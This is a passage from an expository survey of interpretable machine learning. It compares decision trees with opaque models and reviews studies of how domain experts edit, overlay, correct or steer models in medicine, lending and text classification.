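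To recognise a shadow anywhere in an image, a tree would need separate branches for each position. This is a far worse version of the replication problem that Pagallo described. Image networks avoid it by applying the same small set of weights at every position, so they can recognise a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another.

Sound has the same problem. If a recording of a heartbeat starts half a second later, every measurement moves to a different column. With free text, a tree can test whether a word occurs, but such tests can't distinguish "no fever, but chest pain since Monday" from "no chest pain, but fever since Monday", because both contain the same words.

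A tree can work well once someone has turned the raw data into meaningful features. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues used ten datasets, one of which describes 4,601 emails by 57 features, most of them word frequencies. On this dataset, CART identified spam with 90.8 per cent accuracy. A word's frequency does not depend on where the word appears in the message, and a reader can understand a split such as "does 'free' make up at least 1 per cent of the words?"

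For harder tasks, the features usually come from another deep network. In a benchmark of 40 datasets that combine tables with images or text, models that cannot process images receive 30 numbers summarising each image. A tree could use these numbers too, but the question "is number 17 at least 0.4?" would mean nothing to a radiologist. SemTree avoids this problem by using questions in ordinary words, but an opaque language model answers them.

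### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the idea that people must choose between accuracy and readability. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), she argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

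Rudin also argued that readable models can become more accurate over the course of a project. A team that understands its model can spot errors in the data that it may never find with an opaque model, then correct them and train a better model. Benchmarks can't measure this benefit, because everyone has to use the same finished dataset.

Several results in this section support Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Optimal trees with at most 32 leaves were nearly as accurate as much larger trees across 109 datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also cites a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

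Decision trees are often not the most accurate readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, limiting trees to a depth of six. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, the best methods were an additive model of the kind that GAM Changer edits and a program that searches for a short formula, and trees did clearly worse. On the 79 datasets with two possible outcomes, the additive model had a slight lead, and most of the other methods, including trees, performed too similarly to rank.

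Trees also ranked lower on numerical predictions when the test cases had outcomes in a range missing from the training data. A leaf predicts the average of its training cases, so a tree trained only on hospital stays of up to ten days cannot predict one of twenty. The study compared only readable models. It did not include random forests, boosted trees or standard deep networks, so it cannot show how far readable models are behind opaque ones in accuracy.

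The evidence against Rudin's view comes from the largest datasets and the newest networks. Greedy trees kept gaining accuracy as they grew to thousands of nodes, which suggests that some datasets contain real patterns too detailed for a small tree. On TabArena, the strongest version of TabPFN, a pretrained network, beat the best model without such pretraining in 96 per cent of comparisons. Simple models were unlikely to match it if tuned boosted trees could not.

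These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an opaque model can win nearly every comparison and still be only slightly more accurate in most of them. For tabular data, the dispute is mostly about how much a small difference in accuracy matters. There is little dispute about images and sound. The differences between methods for growing trees are also small compared with the 19-point difference between hand-edited and read-only models in the CoExplain experiment.

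### Thousands of trees that fit the same data

Rudin is optimistic partly because many good models can exist for one dataset. If thousands of different models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, counted such trees for a rule with the same form as the clinic's referral rule: A and B are both present, or C, D and E are all present. Five signs can occur in 32 combinations. In each of 100 trials, a computer received the right answers for 20 combinations and built every tree that fit them perfectly. On average, 377 different trees with eight splits fit the 20 answers, and about 18 of these were right about the other 12 combinations. About 5,000 trees with 13 splits fit the 20 answers.

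All of these trees fitted the data perfectly, so fit could not be used to choose among them. Choosing the smallest was not reliable either, because trees with five splits were more accurate on the remaining combinations than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. Still, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate one. A physician who knows that signs A and B matter only together could rule out many of the wrong trees immediately.

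Researchers call a set of nearly equal models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The method in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) finds every small tree that comes close to the best one. A newer method, in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), produces the trees in order from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first hundred. It includes a tree if

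score of the tree ≤ (1 + ε) × score of the best tree

where a lower score is better and the user chooses ε. Suppose the score is the number of mistakes plus one point per leaf. The heart tree makes 14 mistakes and has five leaves, so it scores 19. If that is the best possible score and ε is 0.1, the set includes every tree that scores up to 20.9. A tree with four leaves and 16 mistakes would qualify, and so would one with five leaves and 15 mistakes.

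An expert can use such a set to apply knowledge that the records lack. A cardiologist might pick a tree that avoids an expensive test, follows the order of a normal examination or uses a familiar threshold. TimberTrek, the program for exploring thousands of small trees, supports this kind of choice. Choosing a tree this way lowers training accuracy by at most the small amount that ε allows, while a manual edit has no such limit. But the set contains only trees that fit the records well, so it doesn't help when the records are misleading, as in the asthma case.

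### What an average hides from someone with one dataset

The model with the best average score across many datasets may not be the best for a hospital's own dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives scores for boosted trees and for TabPFN-3, the version before TabPFN-3.5, on eight medical datasets. The table shows the scores for four of these datasets, where 1 is a perfect score.

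| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The network and the boosted trees each led on four of the eight datasets. The network's lead on diabetes and heart disease was smaller than the variation in the scores, so it may be due to chance. The boosted trees' lead on the two intensive care datasets was much clearer. A hospital that chose a model for intensive care by its average rank on TabArena could have picked the worse one.

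The size and other properties of a dataset are little help in predicting which model will be more accurate on it. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which of two models would do better on each of 51 datasets. Predictions that ignored the datasets' properties were right 78 per cent of the time, and predictions that used 277 properties were right 76 per cent of the time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports a similar failure for readable models on tasks with two possible outcomes, and recommends training several models and comparing them.

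Most benchmarks also divide the cases at random, so the test patients come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes datasets where the test cases come from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on it overall, but tuned ordinary networks still do better on the new-group, later-period and very large datasets. A hospital that plans to use a model for five years should train it only on earlier patients and test it on the most recent ones.

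On a small dataset, even a careful test may not show which model is more accurate. If a team sets aside a fifth of the Statlog heart data for testing, it has 54 test patients, and each one counts for 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The average advantage of optimal trees over greedy ones at depth five is 1.7 points, which is less than one patient. At 85 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 points in either direction. With so few patients, a team could easily miss a real advantage for the opaque model, but it would also have little evidence that giving up a readable tree is worthwhile.

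## Ways for experts to adjust an opaque model

A hospital may choose an opaque model for its extra accuracy. Its experts then cannot directly move a threshold or relabel a leaf. CoExplain addresses this by converting the network into a tree and back, but experts also have other ways to influence the predictions.

| Method | What the expert changes | Whose prediction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The records or features the model learns from | Anyone's |
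| Rule overlay | A rule that approximates the model | People to whom only one of the old and new rules applies |
| Concept correction | One fact that a network has detected in one case | That person's only |
| Tree with a language model | An answer, a question or a branch | One person's, or that of everyone who reaches the question |

### Changing the data and retraining

The program *EXMOS* (2024) lets healthcare experts choose what a model learns from. For example, a physician who thinks diastolic blood pressure is unimportant for predicting diabetes can untick it, and one who wants to leave out patients over 80 can set an upper age limit. The program then trains a new model and updates its explanations.

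Such a change can alter any patient's prediction. Without blood pressure, for example, the new model may weigh every other feature differently. If patients over 80 are left out of the training data, the model still makes predictions for them, using only what it learned from younger patients' records.

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, tested this approach with 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had cared for people with diabetes. The model was a collection of boosted trees. Participants saw its most important risk factors, rules that approximate it and a data quality score. Half chose features and ranges by hand, while the other half could only review and select automatic corrections. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly.

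Of the people who worked by hand, 84 per cent produced a model more accurate than the original, compared with 67 per cent of those who used the automatic method. Individual attempts succeeded less often. About 71 per cent of manual attempts and 51 per cent of automatic ones raised accuracy.

It is hard to say how much medical knowledge contributed to this. Participants could keep trying until the accuracy figure rose, so some of the gains may be chance, as with hand-edited trees. Sixty of the 74 were in their twenties, so few can have had long careers. Some worried about doing damage, and one warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky". Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that co-workers approve each other's changes and that the software let users undo them.

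### Retraining on a new rule

Sometimes an expert knows exactly which rule should change. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that approves loans for people over 30 who earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank lowers the age limit to 26, but its model was trained on years of records in which younger applicants were refused. The bank could relabel the old records, which takes a lot of work, or wait for new ones, which leaves the model wrong until then.

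Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, propose generating the missing records. The expert writes the new rule, often by changing one that the software has extracted from the model. The program then picks existing applicants and creates artificial ones that lie between them and similar people. From a 27-year-old who earns 60,000 and a 29-year-old who earns 70,000, it might create a 28-year-old who earns 65,000, with the label "approve". It adds a batch of these records, retrains the model and keeps the batch only if a score falls. In the simplest case, the score is

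J = (share of cases the rule covers × disagreement with the rule) + (share of other cases × error on them)

The second term makes damage elsewhere less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose the rule covers 500 of 10,000 applicants. A new batch cuts the model's disagreements with the rule from 200 to 50, but raises its errors on the other 9,500 applicants from 1,425 to 1,520. The score falls from 0.1625 to 0.157, so the program keeps the batch, although the model now makes 95 more mistakes on applicants the rule does not cover. The score also does not reflect changes that cancel out. If retraining corrects 100 predictions outside the rule and makes 100 others there wrong, the second term stays the same.

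Two experts may also write rules that contradict each other. Alkan and colleagues suggest excluding the cases where the rules overlap, giving those cases a mixture of the two labels, or asking the experts to agree.

Experts may not agree on which corrections a model should learn from. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examines clinicians' edits to medical documents as training data, and separates edits that would improve the documents for everyone from those that reflect one clinician's taste. Experts who sorted 25 edits this way all agreed on only 16. A hospital that retrains its model on every correction could therefore teach it one clinician's habits.

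### Placing rules over the model

Daly and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a layer of editable rules, called an overlay. The expert sees a prediction and a short rule that approximates how the model reached it. If the expert changes "age over 30" to "age over 26", the program stores both versions.

A 28-year-old with a master's degree and an income of 60,000 then applies, and the model rejects the application. This applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one, so the program changes the age to 31 in a copy of the application and runs the model again. If the model approves the copy, age was the obstacle, and the bank approves the loan. If the model still rejects it, perhaps because of the applicant's debts, the outcome depends on whether the program uses a soft constraint, which keeps the model's second decision, or a hard constraint, which lets the expert's rule override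 it.

The change is local, because a 24-year-old or a 45-year-old gets the same answer as before. It also takes effect immediately and survives retraining, since the program stores it outside the model. A hospital could use the same idea for asthma by changing a patient's asthma entry from "yes" to "no" before the model calculates the risk of dying from pneumonia. That might not be enough for a network that can infer asthma from a record of inhalers.

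However, the rule on the screen only approximates the model. If the model treats applicants cautiously until they are 33, changing the age to 31 may have no effect. Changes to categories can also be arbitrary. If the expert replaces "master's degree" with "doctorate" in a rule, the program randomly assigns applicants with a master's degree a different qualification before rerunning the model, so two identical applicants could get different answers.

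Daly and colleagues simulated the experts in their tests, using rules that a program had learned from the whole of each dataset. This included the cases later used to measure accuracy, which gave the simulated experts an unrealistic advantage. The underlying model was logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, rather than a deep network. In these tests, soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings on the four datasets and mostly did better than hard ones. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the right answer. When the model had seen only 2 per cent of the data, hard constraints did better than ordinary retraining on newly labelled cases, while soft constraints soon fell behind it.

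Overlays also become harder to manage as they grow. Alkan and colleagues, who include several of the overlay's designers, describe it as a short-term patch. One expert could easily write dozens of rules, and someone would have to maintain them alongside the model.

### Correcting the concepts behind a prediction

Overlays need features that people can name, so they are little use for a photograph. Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. This network first detects named concepts in the input, such as streaks and dots in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predicts the label from those concepts. In many such models, the second step is a weighted sum that a person can read.

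Suppose the second step calculates the probability of melanoma as σ(−2 + 3 × streaks + 1 × dots), where σ is the sigmoid used in CoExplain. If the network detects streaks but no dots, the probability is σ(1), or 73 per cent. A dermatologist who sees no streaks can set streaks to 0, which lowers the probability to σ(−2), or 12 per cent.

This correction affects only one patient. The network doesn't change, so if it makes the same mistake on the next photograph, the dermatologist must correct it again.

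Corrections can work well when a program makes them using the right answers. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such corrections raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent. They fixed 41 per cent of the errors and introduced errors in 2.7 per cent of the correct predictions. On photographs of birds, they fixed 61 per cent of the errors but introduced errors in 9.9 per cent of the correct predictions, or about one new mistake for every two fixed.

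Real experts have had less success. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology were asked to tell melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs. The network used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could adjust each one with a slider. Seven clinicians moved sliders 93 times, but only 14 of these moves changed the network's label. Those seven classified 78.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the five who changed nothing.

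The clinicians' changes often improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the network's label. A small network turned the concepts into the label, so the clinicians could not see how much each concept affected it and may have corrected some that had little effect. With 12 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger tests with 705 people recruited online. One task was to spot fraudulent emails using concepts such as "time pressure", which people may judge differently. The other was to tell two sparrow species apart using visible features such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

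| Help from the model | Correct answers, emails | Correct answers, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts added almost nothing on average, and over a third of those who could change them never did. With the sparrows, people who changed at least one concept during the task scored 86 per cent, significantly more than those who saw only the label. They may just have been more careful. But leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference with the emails, which suggests that clear concepts also matter.

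Participants changed only 33 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts for sparrows and 22 per cent for emails. A domain expert might catch more, but would need time to check every concept in every case.

### When right corrections lower accuracy

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used drawings of imaginary robots to find out when corrections fail. The researchers wrote the rule that divides the robots into two types by physical features such as foot shape, so they knew which concepts mattered. An ordinary opaque network classified 88 per cent of the robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model.

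| Concepts in the model | No corrections | All concepts corrected perfectly | All concepts answered by a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ones in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| A list with some foot shapes missing | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |

With the right concepts, predictions were more accurate when the simulated expert corrected fewer of them. Accuracy was 88.6 per cent when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, chosen because it was likely to affect the prediction. If a network detects a concept correctly 95 per cent of the time, an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time will usually make the detection worse.

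The gain also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A language model got about as many concepts right as the simulated expert, but achieved only 11 per cent of the possible gain, compared with the expert's 42 per cent. Most of its mistakes were about the robots' knees, which the network also failed to recognise. Real clinicians may also make the same mistakes as the network, because a blurred photograph is hard for both to read.

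In the second row, the model performed worse than the opaque network even after perfect corrections. Four in ten test robots had a foot shape that was not on the list, so the model had no concept for it that anyone could correct.

The strangest result is in the third row, where correct answers made the model less accurate. A network gives each concept a probability, and the final step can learn to use its exact value. For example, 0.7 might be typical of one type of robot and 0.9 of the other, although both mean "yes". Researchers call this leakage. A correction replaces the probability with 1 or 0, which removes the extra information. Skirzyński and colleagues checked this explanation by rounding the network's own probabilities to 1 or 0. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount.

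*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage need not spoil corrections if the model is designed so that corrections don't overwrite the leaked information. The robot experiment partly supports this. One such design gained five points of accuracy from perfect corrections when it had the right concepts. With the language model's concepts, corrections made no difference, and its accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which a model whose label depends more on its concepts gains more from right corrections and loses more from wrong ones.

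An expert can also edit the final step, which changes predictions for everyone. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated someone who insists that having knees must not count against one type of robot, which set the weight for knees to zero. Without corrections, the edited model was more accurate than the original because it no longer relied on a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unedited model. A team that tested the edited model without any experts using it would miss this smaller benefit from corrections.

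### Trees whose questions a language model answers

A language model can answer questions about a text without being trained on thousands of labelled concepts. *SemTree* arranges such questions in a tree. Each question is in ordinary language and has written criteria for "yes", "no" and "unknown". A separate model, the judge, picks an answer and gives a probability for each option.

The program builds the tree greedily by information gain, as Quinlan's did, but each split has three branches. It also uses the answers the judge gives, right or wrong. If the judge often answers "unknown" for a certain kind of case, the tree can use this as a signal.

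The main test was a set of 8,276 cases, each with a written rule, a person's question and usually some facts about their situation. The possible decisions are "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and "more information needed". In one case, the rule is that people new to tax credits must order a claim form, and someone who has said only where they live asks whether they need the form. When asked whether the facts confirm a required condition, the judge answers "unknown". It then answers "yes" to whether the question is about the rule's topic, and "unknown" to whether the facts show the condition is not met. These answers lead to the decision "more information needed".

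The tree was right in 67.70 per cent of cases, using an average of three questions per case. When asked directly for a decision, the judge was right in 68.23 per cent of cases, about half a percentage point more than the readable tree.

A caseworker can read the tree's structure and see that the judge's answer was "unknown" with a probability of 0.94, but cannot see why. The tree also depends on its judge. When the researchers used a tree built for a different judge with this one, accuracy was only 47.87 per cent. On one question about the same 5,243 cases, the old judge's answers included 199 "yes" and no "unknown", while the new judge's included 2,156 "yes" and 1,244 "unknown". Many cases therefore went down branches meant for others.

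Building a new tree from the new judge's answers raised accuracy to 64.39 per cent, and a round of extra questions raised it to 67.70. An organisation that rents its judge from a supplier would have to retest its tree, and perhaps rebuild it, whenever the supplier updates the model. Rebuilding could lose any edits an expert had made to the old tree.

### Repairing a single question

When a decision is wrong, a reviewer can follow its path through the tree and look for the faulty answer. One test concerned a Chinese policy against advertisements that promise to make people taller, with an exemption for claims about children's development. When a single question covered the whole policy, the judge flagged 42 of 65 advertisements, 24 of them wrongly. The researchers split the policy into a question about the claim and a question about the exemption, which cut the false alarms to 5. But the tree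 missed three violations that the single question had caught, and the researchers did not test the new version on other advertisements.

One of the missed advertisements was for seaweed calcium. The judge had applied the exemption with a probability of 0.51, although the text did not mention children. A reviewer can change that answer to "no", and the program then recalculates the decision.

Changing an answer affects one advertisement, and the judge may make the same mistake about the next. Rewording the question can change the answer for every advertisement that reaches it. Retraining the judge on corrected answers can change any of its answers, so it is no more local than retraining an ordinary network. Adding questions can also have wide effects: the extra round in the test on written rules corrected 975 decisions but made 701 correct ones wrong.

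The largest set of repairs concerned a tree that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 topics.

| Version of the tree | Accuracy | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.04% | 309 |
| With a new cut-off for turning the judge's scores into answers | 84.83% | 253 |
| Also with 14 reworded questions and a judge retrained on 83 corrected answers | 86.16% | 223 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the new cut-off, which a program can choose by testing different values. The rest came after a review of 122 suspicious answers, 83 of which were wrong. *SemTree* does not identify the reviewers or mention any bankers or other domain experts among them, so these results show that the repairs work but not that experts can make them. Even the repaired tree has 223 nodes, far more than any tree in the reading experiments.

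In other tests, a language model did the editing. After training, it raised a tree's accuracy on the 349 cases used for development from 64.47 per cent to 73.35 per cent in one attempt and to 70.20 per cent in another.

Reading the tree for written rules also revealed two questions for which every answer led to the same decision. The judge answered them in 1,786 test cases. A reviewer could delete both without changing any predictions.

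### Expert advice on a tree for investors

*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) included an expert. Its decision trees predict which company founders will succeed, using profiles of 9,892 founders, about a tenth of whom succeeded. A language model proposes yes-or-no questions and answers them for each founder, and the program keeps the question that best separates the successful founders from the rest.

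The expert can then remove a branch, delete trivial questions, or give the program written advice for rebuilding a branch, such as to consider whether a founder worked at a large technology company. The expert doesn't have to write the new questions. But the trees could be up to 18 levels deep, and refining ten of them took two days.

| Average result on new founders | Before the expert's changes | After |
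|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted successes that were real) | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Recall (share of real successes found) | 27.1% | 23.4% |
| Combined score that favours precision | 33.4 | 33.2 |

The expert's edits made the trees more cautious but no better by the researchers' measure. Although the combined score rose from 35.4 to 37.3 on the founders used to guide the edits, the gain disappeared on new founders, as happens when hand edits overfit.

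Xiong and colleagues also mention a company's own version, which was refined at length with advice from venture capitalists and had more than twice the precision. They tested it only once and on a different split of the data, so the higher precision may not come from the advice.

### Clinicians who steer an AI agent

Experts can also direct how a program builds a model, instead of changing the finished model. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient lost consciousness. A language model answers these questions for every patient. The agent then fits a weighted sum of the answers to a few questions, and replaces one question at a time whenever another predicts better. The resulting model is a short list of weighted questions rather than a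 decision tree.

After each round, clinicians and data scientists reviewed the questions, the answers for individual patients and the wrong predictions. The data scientists then turned the clinicians' feedback into new instructions or code. Each round took the team one or two hours.

The first project predicted brain injury in children who had hit their heads. The team of one emergency physician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists wanted a model with five questions.

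| Round | Change before the round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.92 |
| 2 | Removed children who already had scan results or a diagnosis, and required questions about the patient instead of the note | 0.90 |
| 3 | Required each answer to raise or lower the risk in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave the two hospitals equal weight | 0.91 |

The first model had the highest AUC and was the least trustworthy. One of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan, but many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. An automatic search for the most accurate model would have kept this question. In the last round, the AUC at the smaller hospital rose from 0.71 to 0.80, an improvement that is barely visible in the overall AUC.

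In the third round, a language model supplied the expected direction of each effect instead of the physician. If the language model's answers reflect a common misconception, this check will enforce it.

The second project predicted kidney injury after surgery, with an anaesthetist as the clinician. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and then 0.73 over three rounds. On patients from a later period, it went from 0.61 to 0.77 and then 0.76. An established score for the same task reached at most 0.67. The largest improvement came when the team told the agent to consider the type of surgery as well as the patient's health. The original instructions had mentioned only the patient, so part of this gain came from fixing the researchers' omission.

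Feng and colleagues did not run the same number of rounds without clinicians, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of medical advice from that of repeated attempts. But they found that letting the agent search longer within a round did not significantly improve results, which suggests that the feedback helped.

The models are short enough for clinicians to answer the questions at the bedside without a language model. But the weights were fitted to a language model's answers about written notes, and a physician examining a child may judge "altered mental status" differently. The tree for written rules did badly with a new judge, so a hospital should test the model with its own clinicians' answers before using it.
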